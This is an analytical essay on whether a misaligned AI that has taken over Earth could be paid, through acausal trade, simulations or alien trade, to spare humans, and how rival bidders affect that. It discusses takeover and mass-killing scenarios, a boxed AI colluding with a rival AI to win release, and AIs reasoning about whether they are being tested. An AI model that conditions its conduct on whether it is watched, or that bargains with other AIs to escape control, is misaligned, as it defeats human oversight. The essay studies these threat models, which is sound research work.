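# Rival Bidders for Earth and Humanity in Acausal Trade

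## How a misaligned AI could be paid for its treatment of humans

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such an AI would leave any humans alive after taking control of Earth. Some think it might spare them in exchange for payment. Those humans would have nothing to offer, since the AI would hold everything they once owned. But payment might come from civilizations in distant parts of the universe, humans in branches of history where the AI turned out well, or aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space. A friendly bidder is a party that would pay the AI to let humans live in a way those humans would accept. There may also be rival bidders, who would pay for a use of Earth or of humans that conflicts with what the friendly bidders want.

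The idea of paying the AI is recent and has been discussed mostly on internet forums. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a message board that people might deter a rogue AI by leading it to suspect that it was in a simulation built to test its behaviour. His blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and the entry below it listed six ways the plan could fail and rated its chance of working as small but not negligible. Nick Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in his book *Superintelligence*, and Alexey Turchin's paper *Message to Any Future AI* took up Nelson's version. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that neither clever decision theory nor simulation arguments would get humans anything from a superintelligence. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replied that Soares had refuted only the weaker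 versions, and set out a stronger one. The two argued at length in the comments, where Soares conceded two points after Matolcsi proposed a bet. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guessed that about half of living people would die if a misaligned AI took over, with full extinction about 25% likely. He gave possible payments as one reason his figures were not higher.

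### Why the AI would want Earth at all

The stock example of a misaligned AI is the paperclipper, whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward humans, but their bodies, the oceans and the Earth's rock are material for paperclips, or for factories and probes to make more elsewhere. Greenblatt expects that an AI with full power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for energy and materials.

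Earth is a tiny part of what such an AI could own, but *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that this is little reason to expect the AI to spare it. An AI that built a shell around the Sun to catch all its light would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault does not give $77 to whoever asks, despite his wealth, because he can spend it on something he wants.

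A misaligned AI needs a reason to treat humans well, and a payment could be one. Its reserve price is the smallest payment for which it would prefer a deal to its own best use of the same resources. This depends on how much it values an extra unit of resources. A paperclipper has linear returns. It values the billionth planet as much as the first, so it will not give up Earth for a payment worth fewer paperclips than Earth would have yielded. An AI that wants only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish some bounded task has diminishing returns. One more planet adds almost nothing to its prospects, so it would accept a small payment.

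Greenblatt thinks that in either case sparing humans would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A commenter on his post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI that likes humans only slightly would rather have the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to give up that fraction, however large it is in absolute terms. An AI that is paid to spare humans need not care about them in either sense. But if it values resources linearly, the payer has to match the absolute loss, however small a fraction of the total it is.

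Yudkowsky adds that the buyer must be unable to get the same thing for less elsewhere, which rules out most things humans could sell. Even if Arnault values a cookie above $77, he won't pay $77 for it if he can buy one for less. Human labour doesn't meet this condition because the AI can do the same work better with the same sunlight, but paperclips in a place the AI can never reach would meet it.

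### Three ways to pay

One way to reward a misaligned AI for sparing humans is acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do in return. Suppose that humans aligned their AI in one branch of history and that a paperclipper took over in another. (Both branches exist under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.) The successful humans work out what sorts of AI could have beaten them, and whether a paperclipper would spare its humans in exchange for paperclips. If it would, they turn some of their own planets into paperclips. The paperclipper, having predicted that they would do this, leaves its humans alone. The trade works only if the paperclipper values paperclips that it will never see, and only if the humans would have made none for an AI that they predicted would cheat.

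The second route uses simulations, and could work even on an AI that rejects deals of this kind. A rich civilization simulates societies that are about to build AI, lets the simulated AI take over, and rewards it in the outer world if it treats the simulated humans well. A real AI that cannot rule out being one of the simulated ones then has a reason to treat humans well. Greenblatt describes simulations as a way to strike acausal bargains with AIs that are naive about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The two routes overlap in practice, since the payer may have to run a simulation to find out what the AI would do.

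The third route is causal trade, an ordinary exchange between parties who meet. The AI expands until it runs into aliens at the edge of its territory, then sells them something it has kept. This requires no strange reasoning, but Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilizations are probably at least 100 million light years away. The AI would therefore have to store its goods for tens of millions of years before it could sell them. A scan of a human brain is easier to preserve for that long than a human population, which is one reason this route leads to trade in scans.

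### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's proposal is the standard friendly bid. If humanity aligns its AI and settles a large part of the universe, it runs many simulations good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over a world. The simulated AI passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves the humans unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. It must also leave the humans free to live on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, which it can use for anything except torturing sentient beings, while one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

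The AI has to bind itself early, before it becomes capable of finding out whether its world is simulated. It may then colonize as much of space as it wants. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to simulate something so large, but by then the constraint will already be part of its mind.

Matolcsi would give the AI the ten planets for leaving the humans alone, less a deduction in proportion to the number killed during the takeover. It would get two planets if only some human population survived in freedom, or if it killed everyone physically but ran their scanned minds in a virtual world in which they had experiences like those of the original people. Improvements to Earth that the inhabitants did not mind could earn it another ten. He does not regard the offer as a threat, because the simulation's existence leaves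 the AI better off for most goals it could have, even if it refuses the deal.

Someone who values good lives in proportion to their number would not give up ten planets to save one, since the ten could hold more good lives. Matolcsi would make the trade because he does not want his friends and their children killed, and preventing that is worth more to him than some extra planets in a universe full of them. The trade therefore depends on the payer having diminishing returns from extra planets, even when the AI's returns are linear. It also depends on the payer still wanting to save those people when it is time to pay. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai argued that nothing people do today could bind their descendants, who will be safe by then and may see no point in paying.

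### When the deal pays

Matolcsi makes the case in words, but the condition behind it is short enough to write down. Let p be the probability, in the AI's judgement, that it is in a payer's simulation. Let R be the payment and c the cost of sparing humans in a real world. If the AI spares them, it gains R with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. In the simulated case it gives up nothing, because the simulated Earth was never available as matter. The deal pays when

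pR > (1 − p)c.

At p = 0.5, any payment larger than the cost is enough. At p = 0.1 the payment must exceed 9 times the cost, and at p = 0.01 it must exceed 99 times the cost. An offer of ten planets for one is therefore enough for a paperclipper only if it puts the probability of a payer above one in eleven, or about 9%. A commenter on Matolcsi's post, avturchin, started with the probability and reached the same rate, proposing that if the chance of an aligned AI is about 10%, humans should offer ten planets of paperclips for each planet of humans.

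The condition also applies to acausal trade if p is the payers' share of all the branches the AI cares about and the remaining branches are like its own. If the AI instead considers a single payer who exists somewhere with probability p, and bears the cost whether or not that payer exists, the condition becomes pR > c and the 99 becomes 100.

Running more simulations to raise p achieves nothing with an AI that maximizes expected resources, since a million simulations that give it ten planets each are worth exactly as much to it as one that gives it ten million. Soares and another commenter, habryka, both held that the number of simulations alone makes no difference. Matolcsi accepted this for AIs of that kind, but kept the large number for AIs that reason more like humans and might care about the odds of being in a simulation as such.

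The value of c could be more than one planet, because sparing humans might slow the AI's expansion, and galaxies move out of reach during any delay. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a one-year delay would lose three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might seize territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss at one part in a hundred million at most, and he thinks people would readily give one part in ten million of their resources to cover it. Like the ten planets, that payment is ten times the AI's loss, so it works only if p is above 9%. At p = 0.01, the payers would need to give about one part in a million, ten times what Matolcsi expects to raise easily. With Ord's lower figure for the loss, one part in ten million would be enough down to a p of about 0.2%.

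Payers cannot spend more than they own, so the trade works only if p is high enough. Soares, whose comments Matolcsi quotes, imagined a humanity that was 75 even coin-flips away from success. The surviving branches would then have a weight of about 3 in 10²³, and all their matter together would hardly buy a single star from a paperclipper with linear returns. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He would also count civilizations roughly like ours, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago, not only the branches that split off at the last moment.

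### When someone else is buying

The discussion so far assumes one bidder, but an AI that accepts an offer from one party can accept offers from others. Soares included "competing offers" among his reasons for expecting Matolcsi's scheme to fail. Somebody might want to replace Earth with gold obelisks, other simulators might reward different conduct, and aliens might want human scans for their own purposes. In the comments to his post, Greenblatt estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive, assuming that the AIs care about such trade and that nobody else offers more for some other outcome.

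With a single bidder, the friendly payment only has to exceed the AI's reserve price, but if a rival wants something incompatible, the payment also has to beat the rival's bid. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance to a friendly payer offering ten planets and a 10% chance to a rival offering thirty, and that either deal would require it to give up one planet. The friendly offer is then worth two planets in expectation and the rival's is worth three. Both are well above the reserve price, but the humans lose because the AI takes the higher offer.

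Whether two bids are incompatible depends on what the bidders want. The AI could divide Earth between buyers, but it can sell the same matter only once, since the same atoms cannot be both an obelisk and an ocean. Similarly, it could deliver some people to one buyer and some to another, but it cannot keep the same person both free and caged at the same time. Humans do not strictly need Earth, however. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might put them in shelters while it wrecked the planet, which would leave most of the matter for another buyer. A friendly bidder who, like Matolcsi, wants people to live freely on Earth is bidding for both the humans and the planet, and so has more rivals to beat.

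Stored minds are scans detailed enough to run or rebuild a person later. They also take the fewest resources to keep. Greenblatt suggests that preserving humans only in this form might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources. One commenter on his post remarked that a scan is "tradeable to the widest variety of beings". Unlike the other goods, scans can be copied, so a friendly buyer can get one without outbidding anyone. But even outbidding everyone would not protect the people scanned, because the AI could still sell copies to other buyers unless somebody also paid it not to.

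## Buyers who want Earth's matter for something else

Soares uses a giant gold obelisk as his example of a rival use for a planet. The obelisk stands for anything a distant buyer might prefer to a human settlement.

### Why humans, rather than obelisks?

The obelisks appear near the end of Soares's 2022 essay, in an invented dialogue with someone who hopes for rescue. By then the speaker has given up on getting half the universe and wants a single star system. The speaker suggests that the AI may get little from the last star system it owns, and that friends elsewhere in the multiverse might pay it for a few more.

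Soares replies that those who could trade with the AI have only a little concern for other worlds, spread over far too many goals, and he sees no reason why they would pick humans over obelisks. Even if the AI were willing to auction star systems, he doubts that "a star system for your creators" would win. He allows that some aliens might own so much matter, and get so little from the last of it, that they would build huge piles of paperclips in exchange for a few spared species. But he regards this as relying on the charity of strangers.

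A star system is far more than humans need, and Soares agrees that an asteroid is easier to get than a star. A small budget is more likely to cover a smaller request, but asking for less does not help against a rival who will offer more for each ton.

Soares's argument combines two kinds of competition. The first is outbidding: other buyers may want the same matter, in which case the AI has a better offer and friendly bidders have to raise theirs. The second comes from concern spread over many goals. Friendly bidders may spend their resources on other causes, so that their offer for humans is too small or never arrives. The AI could then turn Earth into paperclips even if nobody else had bid for it. Obelisks can figure in the second kind as well as the first, since a civilization that cares a little about humans and a little about obelisks might spend everything on obelisks at home.

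### Other claims on the same charity

The clearest case of competition for charity is in a comment Soares wrote under his essay. A reader had asked about branches of history where humans succeeded at alignment. Soares hoped that those humans would come to care about all sentient beings, but said it did not follow that they should pay paperclippers to "unkill their creators". They could perhaps do more good by buying the stored minds of dead aliens at the edge of their own territory and running them.

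He did not compare how many planets each rescue would take, but a rough comparison favours rescuing the aliens. Suppose that the surviving humans set aside 100 planets for rescues, and that a paperclipper in another branch gives them a one in ten chance of existing. It would want about ten planets for each one it spares, so the 100 planets would rescue about ten worlds. A paperclipper at the border can see its customers, so it does not discount their offer for the chance that they don't exist. It also has the scans in storage already, and might sell a whole species for much less than a planet. A buyer who wants to rescue as many species as possible would therefore buy from the paperclipper at the border first, and might have nothing left for Earth.

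Two years later, in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares described a trade-off between how much payers care and how many others they have to help. Humans whose history split from ours very recently would care most about the people here, but he expected nearly all of them to be dead too. Humans whose history split from ours earlier, and alien species, include more survivors, but those survivors also have "loads and loads" of other lost populations to worry about. Even payers who were buying insurance rather than giving to charity might have better uses for the money. Soares imagined a competent civilization with a few rogue members who might launch an AI too early. That civilization could work out what the AI would want and make it an offer directly. He expected payers to spend their spare budget on many such options before anyone noticed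 humans.

The commenter habryka raised an alternative that would take fewer resources than saving humanity in another universe. In a universe where he already had an aligned superintelligence, he could simulate humanity or build a replica of Earth as a reserve, and he was not sure he would prefer saving humanity in the other universe to doing that.

These alternatives reduce what others are willing to spend on Earth, but a large number of doomed species is not a problem in itself. In the same comments, Greenblatt suggested, as a conservative guess, that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of its share on saving aliens, which makes a fund of one part in a hundred million of all resources. Suppose misaligned AIs hold the other 99%, and each would lose one part in five billion of its territory by sparing its makers, which is Ord's figure for a year's delay.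 The fund would then be about fifty times what is needed to compensate them all. At Matolcsi's upper figure for the delay, one part in a hundred million, it would only just be enough. The 99% could contain a hundred doomed worlds or a trillion without changing this result, as long as each AI loses the same fraction of its territory.

Soares accepted the 1% for evolved life, most of it not human, but doubted that it would give a millionth of its resources to aliens rather than to its own kind. If it gave a billionth, the fund would cover only about one species in twenty, even at Ord's figure. The argument about charity therefore depends mainly on how much evolved life would give to aliens.

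Soares had another reason to expect little generosity. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. If so, giving away a planet would lose more than a proportional share of the universe's value. One commenter called this "astronomically wrong" and thought two rooms with a trillion people each were virtually as good as one room with two trillion. Soares said he was unsure whether human values have diminishing returns at that scale.

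He also raised two difficulties about where the payments should go. In one, humans survive in 1% of branches, AIs that want paperclips win in another 1%, AIs that want obelisks win in another 1%, and so on. The survivors then have many different AIs to pay and cannot easily tell what each one wanted. Matolcsi replied that the survivors could estimate how often each goal occurs and divide their payments in the same proportions. The variety of goals need not increase the total payment. With 99 doomed branches of equal weight, the survivors need to pay at least 99 planets to free one planet in each, whether all the AIs want paperclips or each wants something different.

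The other objection was that distant traders might waste resources on plausible civilizations that never existed. The commenter avturchin thought such errors would cancel out, since a wrong guess about one species is a correct guess about another. Soares withdrew the objection after Matolcsi proposed their bet.

### What an obelisk buyer does to the price of Earth

If a friendly bidder has money and makes an offer for Earth, an obelisk buyer who wants matter and does not care which planet it comes from may have little effect on the price.

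Suppose the AI owns a million planets and values each at 1, which is what it would get by turning the planet into paperclips. Offers are measured by their value to the AI, discounted for the chance that the bidder does not exist. Obelisk buyers offer 1.5 per planet for a thousand planets, and the AI accepts, which leaves it with 999,000. A friendly bidder offers 1.01 for Earth, which is more than the AI would get by turning Earth into paperclips. The AI gains nothing by putting an obelisk on Earth rather than on another planet, so it accepts both offers.

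Earth's price stays near 1 even if the obelisk buyers want 999,999 of the million planets, because Earth can be the one they do not get. If they will pay 1.5 each for all million, no planet is left over, and the friendly bidder has to offer more than 1.5 for Earth. Rivals therefore raise Earth's price only if they want everything the AI has to sell.

Soares's example of a competing offer leaves out this condition. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he imagined another AI that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper would turn its last planet into staples. A paperclipper with one planet left could not sell it to both the staple maker and a friend of humanity. But Soares also puts a star system at about one part in 10²⁴ of the reachable universe, so an AI that owned most of it would have an enormous number of other star systems to sell. Staple and obelisk buyers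 would together have to bid for nearly all of them before the AI could demand more for Earth.

Earth does differ from other planets in that sparing it may delay the AI's expansion. Suppose the AI loses a hundred distant planets to the delay. Its reserve price for Earth is then 101 instead of 1. If obelisk buyers would have paid 1.5 for every planet, the reserve price rises to 151.5, because the AI could have sold them Earth and the hundred lost planets. If they want only a thousand planets, the reserve price stays at 101, because the AI would have made the lost planets into paperclips anyway.

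### Building the obelisks at home

Some of Soares's other remarks suggest that few buyers would offer 1.5 for every planet. He argued that friendly aliens would not buy humans half a universe from a paperclipper, because they would have to fill half a universe with paperclips in return. Because of transaction costs and other frictions, making paperclips takes the fewest resources in the paperclipper's own universe, and buying flourishing civilizations takes the fewest in a universe with an aligned AI. He asked why surviving humans would trade half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of fun when they could spend the same resources on fun directly.

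Soares used this point against friendly bidders and did not apply it to the obelisks, but it seems to work at least as well against buyers who want obelisks. A buyer that does not care where its obelisks stand has to make paperclips at home in exchange for them, when it could have used the same matter to make obelisks.

A little algebra shows that there may be no price on which the two sides can agree. Let a be the weight of the AI's branch of reality and b the weight of the buyer's, and suppose that both sides accept these weights and have linear returns. The buyer turns R of its planets into paperclips, and the AI turns one of its planets into obelisks. Counting in planets of whatever each side wants, the AI gains

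bR − a,

and the buyer gains

a − bR.

The two gains add up to zero, so one side can gain only if the other loses. If the buyer makes an offer worth 1.5 to the AI, it gives up 1.5 planets of obelisks at home, in weighted terms, and gets one planet of obelisks here. Transaction costs make the deal worse. The same holds for Soares's staple maker if it and the paperclipper both have linear returns.

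Matolcsi made a similar argument about a different rival, an AI that tries to outbid humans by running its own simulations. In the thread under his post, he pointed out that some humans would give much more than one planet to save Earth. An AI with linear returns would not give more than one planet for one planet, so he thought it would have trouble outbidding humans.

The cost of building at home therefore limits what an obelisk buyer will bid. The buyer could still have reasons to buy here, some more threatening to Earth than others.

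If the AI has diminishing returns, it might give up a planet for a promise that costs the payer a hundredth of a planet. Obelisk buyers would then find planets cheaper here than at home, and buyers with linear returns would want every planet on offer. They could bid the price up to nearly one planet, a hundred times what the friendly bidder had hoped to pay. This is a problem for the hopeful speaker in Soares's dialogue, who was counting on the AI to place little value on its last star system. Soares told Greenblatt that a deal's chances depend on how the AI's goals saturate and on "who else is bidding". In this example the two are connected, because an AI that sells cheaply attracts more bidders. But the price would stay below one planet, and Matolcsi and others like him would still gladly pay that.

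The buyer could also have diminishing returns, but that alone is not enough. A civilization that already has all the obelisks it wants can spare matter to trade for more, but has no use for another one here. It would need a reason to count obelisks separately in each place, such as wanting one in every galaxy. An order that small would leave the AI with plenty of other planets.

A buyer could justify a higher bid if the AI's universe is better suited to making what the buyer wants. If gold is so rare in the buyer's universe that the buyer needs two planets to make what the AI can make from one, it could offer up to two of its own planets for each of the AI's, and it would still gain by offering 1.5. Even so, it would raise the bid needed for Earth only if it wanted nearly all of the AI's planets, or if Earth were unusually good for making obelisks.

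The most dangerous buyer is one who wants the obelisk to stand on Earth, because neither another planet nor an obelisk built at home would satisfy them. If this buyer bid 1.5 for Earth alone, friendly bidders would have to bid more than 1.5, even if nobody wanted any other planet.

### How Soares could answer

Soares could reply that the same reasoning removes most of the friendly bidders, because someone who wants there to be happy people, and does not care who they are or where they live, can create them at home. The remaining friendly bidders care about these particular people, and they would face rivals who are just as specific about wanting Earth. Soares could then ask a narrower version of his original question, which is why human survival should attract the highest bid of all the things somebody might want done with this planet.

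Humans in surviving branches have an obvious connection to Earth and its people, but it is harder to see why someone in another universe would want an obelisk on this planet in particular. Preferences about Earth should therefore favour humans more often than preferences about matter in general do, though nobody has estimated by how much.

Soares would probably say that those surviving branches are too few and have too many other claims on their resources. He did allow that they might spend some stars on a mixture of likely AI goals in return for humans getting an asteroid in many places, provided that transaction costs were low, returns diminished sufficiently, and the two sides had enough visibility into each other. None of these conditions involves obelisk buyers, and his case against rescue is stronger when it rests on the surviving branches' limited charity than on a rival bid for the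 same matter.

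## Other simulators and other AIs as bidders

Unlike obelisk buyers, who trade for matter, a simulator can reward an AI for its behaviour. Matolcsi wants humanity's descendants to reward simulated AIs for sparing humans, but other civilizations and other AIs could reward them for something else. An AI that cannot tell whether its world is a simulation has to consider the wishes of anyone who might be running it.

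### Adding up the offers

The condition given earlier for when a deal pays assumed that every simulator was friendly. To allow for others, let w be the weight the AI gives to real worlds like the one it sees, and c the cost of sparing humans there. Let f be the weight it gives to friendly simulations, each of which pays R. Suppose there are also rival simulations, with weight r, which pay S to an AI that gets rid of its humans. Sparing them is the better choice if

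fR > wc + rS.

Simulators who don't care what happens to humans do not appear in the formula. Suppose c is one planet and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in a real world or a friendly simulation. Any payment above one planet is then enough. Now suppose it realizes there are eight indifferent simulations for every friendly one. Its chances of being in a real world and in a friendly simulation both fall from 50% to 10%, so a payment just above one planet is still enough. If the simulators running those eight each paid two planets for an Earth without humans, the friendly simulator would have to pay more than 17.

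### Why would simulators reward kindness?

In his 2022 essay, Soares saw no particular reason for simulators to give a paperclipper extra resources for being nice to humans. They might just as well reward it for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. He did not suggest that the AI should take the corkscrew possibility seriously. He thought people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well.

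Neither of his alternatives conflicts much with sparing humans. If the reward grew with the number of corkscrews, an AI could turn nearly all of space into corkscrews, leave one planet alone, and lose very little. A paperclipper judged on its paperclips would lose one planet's worth, plus whatever it lost through delay. A simulator who wants something particular done to Earth or its people is harder to accommodate.

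Matolcsi answered in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the AI would ask who might want to simulate this moment on Earth. The obvious candidates are the descendants of Earth's civilization, which could be either humans with an aligned AI or a misaligned AI that defeated them. He thought the humans would have at least as good a reason as the misaligned AI to run such simulations, and probably a better one, so the chance that a simulator is friendly should be at least as high as the chance that humanity wins. He also hoped that the AI would find his post and treat it as evidence that some humans meant to keep their side of the trade.

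Matolcsi listed an excess of simulators as the fourth way the plan could fail. The AI might think of so many reasons for simulating Earth that a successful humanity no longer stood out. It might then ignore simulators and do what it would have done anyway, or obey the most likely ones, which might not be friendly to humans. Matolcsi could not rule this out, but he found it quite unlikely that many other candidates would be as plausible as a successful humanity. The formula partly supports him, because an AI that maximizes expected resources has no reason to ignore a friendly offer just because it comes from one simulator among many.

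Soares wrote in the comments that most rival offers would probably come from sources other than simulators, such as AIs in other doomed branches. Another commenter asked why a paperclipper would not also run simulations and reward young AIs that rewrote themselves to want paperclips. Matolcsi replied that he and many other humans would give up a galaxy in the worlds where they win to keep Earth in the worlds where they lose. He expected that a distant AI would rarely want something in our universe as badly, because nothing it wants to keep is already here.

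### Counter-simulations

A misaligned AI that wins on Earth has something here to keep, and another commenter on Matolcsi's post described how the AI might defend it. In the comment, which begins "Two can play this game," the AI takes over and then runs its own simulations, in which a young AI that simply pursues its goals does well. These simulations can be short and need little detail, since they only have to fool an AI that has just become able to take over. If most simulations are of this kind, a young AI will conclude that humans are probably not testing it.

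The number required depends on how often each side wins. Suppose that humans win in a fraction p of branches and run s simulations in each, while the AI wins in the rest and runs n simulations in each. The share of simulations run by humans is

q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)n).

To reduce the human share to q, the AI therefore needs

n = sp(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q),

which is close to sp/q when p and q are both small.

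Suppose that humans win in 1% of branches (p = 0.01) and run one million simulations in each of them (s = one million). If the AI runs no counter-simulations, human-run simulations outweigh real takeovers by about 10,000 to one, so an AI that reasons from these frequencies would be almost certain that it was in a human-run simulation. To cut the human share to 0.001, the AI has to run about ten million simulations in each branch that it wins. That is only ten times as many per branch as humans run, but the AI wins 99 times as often, so its simulations outweigh theirs by about 1,000 to one. Humans would then have to run about a billion simulations per branch to restore an even split. If both sides ran the same number per branch, the human share would be p, or 1%.

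The commenter estimated that humans would have to spend on the order of c/p on simulations and rewards. At p = 0.01, this is about a hundred times what the AI loses by sparing them, close to the 99 times required without counter-simulations. The commenter compared the situation to Alice and Bob both wanting a chocolate pie. If Alice would win a fight for it with probability 1 − p, they may settle by giving Bob a share of about p, and Bob could not get a larger share by simulating Alice many times. The commenter worried that humanity's share might be enough for only one year of survival instead of a billion.

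Greenblatt suggested that one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to keep the AI from killing humans. If humanity's share were 1%, it would have a million times that amount.

### What the extra simulations change

The commenter also doubted that the two sides would need an arms race, because the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that maximizes expected resources.

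Suppose the humans in each branch that they win give 200 planets in total, divided among their million simulations. At p = 0.01, sparing humans then has an expected gain of two planets and an expected loss of 0.99 of a planet. Now suppose the AI adds ten million simulations in each of its own branches, none of which gives anything. The young AI's chance of being in a human-run simulation falls from more than 99.9% to about 0.1%, but the expected gain and loss from sparing humans stay the same. Counter-simulations that give nothing therefore have no effect on an AI that reasons this way.

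The victorious AI could add rewards for ruthlessness. But if a paperclipper gives a planet to a simulated paperclipper, the recipient will turn it into paperclips, just as the giver would have. The total number of paperclips stays the same, so an AI that cares about the total gains nothing by earning the reward.

This reasoning does not apply to an AI that cares about its own survival or its own reward signal, because simulators could give a simulated copy something it values. Matolcsi originally hoped to get more than Earth from an AI of this kind. His simulators would ask it to build a successor aligned with humans, hand over power, and keep only some protection for itself. They would guarantee its survival if it did this, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate.

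Matolcsi noted that instead of handing over power, the AI might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own early life, and give every copy eternal life and success. He did not know which it would prefer. He expected it to spare humans either way, since that takes few resources and would markedly improve its chances if humans were running the simulation. The self-simulation plan is therefore a more serious rival for control of the universe than for Earth.

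The counter-simulations also have a timing problem. By the time the AI has the resources to run ten million of them, it has already killed or spared its humans, and no later simulation can change that. Its reason for running them would have to be that its younger self had counted on it to do so. Wei Dai doubts whether humanity's descendants would give up resources for something they no longer need, and that doubt applies equally to the AI.

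### If the first AI is a poor reasoner

Matolcsi agreed that only expected payments should matter to an ideal reasoner, but he thought the other commenters were too confident that the first AI to take over would be an ideal reasoner. They had in mind an AI that follows updateless decision theory, acting on the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Matolcsi saw a decent chance that the AI would use something closer to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own action will cause. He called this very common among humans. Someone disputed the comparison, replying that people don't respond to threats the way the theory recommends.

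An AI that considers only the effects of its actions may ignore a trade with a distant civilization but still care about whether it is in a simulation, because being nice could then cause a simulator to reward it. Matolcsi kept the large number of simulations in his plan because of AIs like this.

Another commenter argued that an AI open to arguments based on the number of simulations would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first. Someone pointed out in reply that Matolcsi's offer leaves the AI with more resources in expectation, so an AI need not be gullible to accept it. That answers the objection for the offer of ten planets for one, but not for the request to hand over power, which relies on the AI's attitude to simulations.

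Greenblatt expected competition to remove such unusually good bargains. If a few simulations that used little compute were enough to obtain a planet, more simulators would run them, and each would have to offer more for the AI to consider its offer. This would continue until the resources needed to obtain another planet were worth about as much as the planet. Other civilizations would end up with most of the AI's resources, and humanity's descendants would have to trade with them. Matolcsi agreed that trying to get more than Earth would probably fail because others would be running simulations too.

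He still had some hope for Earth, because humanity's descendants might be the first simulators the AI thinks of. The promise to leave humans alone would then already be part of its code when other offers occurred to it, so any bad deals it made later might not matter.

If the AI thinks of a rival first, the order works against humans. A rival who wanted humans gone could ask for the same kind of permanent commitment, and no later offer would bring humans back. The friendly bidder therefore has to be the first one this kind of AI thinks of, in addition to making the best offer, which is all an ideal reasoner would require.

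### A rival that asks for less

In each of these cases, the AI has already won and others are trying to buy something from it. Soares also described competition at an earlier stage, when humans still have something to sell. In his example, people keep a paperclipper locked in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. If competing teams use similar designs and are not far behind, the next misaligned AI could ask for less, and the paperclipper might make a deal with it instead.

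Soares gave this only a sentence, but it could work as follows. If the paperclipper turns down the humans' terms, it stays in its box and another team releases its own AI, which takes over. The second AI can promise the paperclipper 60% of the universe for refusing the humans, who offered 50%. The second AI then gets 40% instead of nothing, and the humans get nothing.

The humans could lower their demand to 30%, leaving the paperclipper 70%. The second AI could then ask for only 20%. Neither has a better alternative than a deal, so they would keep undercutting each other until they were asking for almost nothing in return for release. The AIs may also trust each other more easily than humans could trust either of them. Each side has to predict whether the other will keep the deal later, and two AIs with similar designs might manage this from inside their boxes. Soares thought humans would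 find it very hard to tell an honest paperclipper from a treacherous one.

Underbidding is a problem before the takeover because the paperclipper needs only one seller to release it. After the takeover, it no longer needs to be released and can accept payment from many buyers at once. The humans who lost their bargaining power before the takeover cannot get it back, but friendly bidders in other branches do not face the same pressure to underbid each other.

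### Which simulators would the AI listen to?

Later in 2024, Matolcsi gave another, less reassuring example of competing simulators in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024). In the example, humans have built an Oracle, a superintelligence that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a dispute with neighbouring aliens, they ask it whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and whether their president will approve if they give in. By any normal calculation, humans would win the war. The aliens' demands are unjust, and humans would lose a great deal by meeting them.

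The Oracle reasons that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take few resources to run, so most Oracles in its position are probably simulated. The most likely purpose of such a simulation is to influence real Oracles that reason the same way. Human values are rather unusual among civilizations, while those of the enemy aliens are more common, so the Oracle expects most simulators to favour the aliens. These simulators would show it a satisfied president if it recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The Oracle therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better, and the humans hand over their border planets.

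In his earlier post, Matolcsi had expected the AI to think first of humanity's descendants, because they would have a special interest in Earth. The simulators in the Oracle story only want to influence important decisions, wherever those occur, and there could be many more civilizations of that kind. Matolcsi assumed that the aliens' values were the more common ones, and noted that it could have been the other way round. The story therefore shows that simulators could affect what happens on Earth without having a special interest in it, but not that most of them would oppose humans.

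Matolcsi blamed the disaster mainly on asking the Oracle for probabilities. A decision made in a real world can affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a small simulation affects almost nothing. If 999 out of 1,000 such Oracles are in simulations, but a real decision affects a million times as many resources as a simulated one, then the real case matters about a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. An adviser that weighted each case by the resources at stake would recommend war.

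He applied the same rule to himself. He thought there was a decent chance he was in a short simulation and would soon see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. But he would not have bet a friend $100 on it, because his winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end.

Some simulators still matter under this rule, since one in a very large universe could offer a simulated AI more than it would ever own in a real one. But the rule does separate simulators who give the AI something it wants from those who only control what it sees. Whoever runs the most simulations can sway a predictor like the Oracle, even if they give it nothing. A paperclipper that weighs its options by the number of paperclips would favor whoever offers the most paperclips. Friendly bidders willing to give up real planets therefore have a better chance with a paperclipper than with an Oracle.

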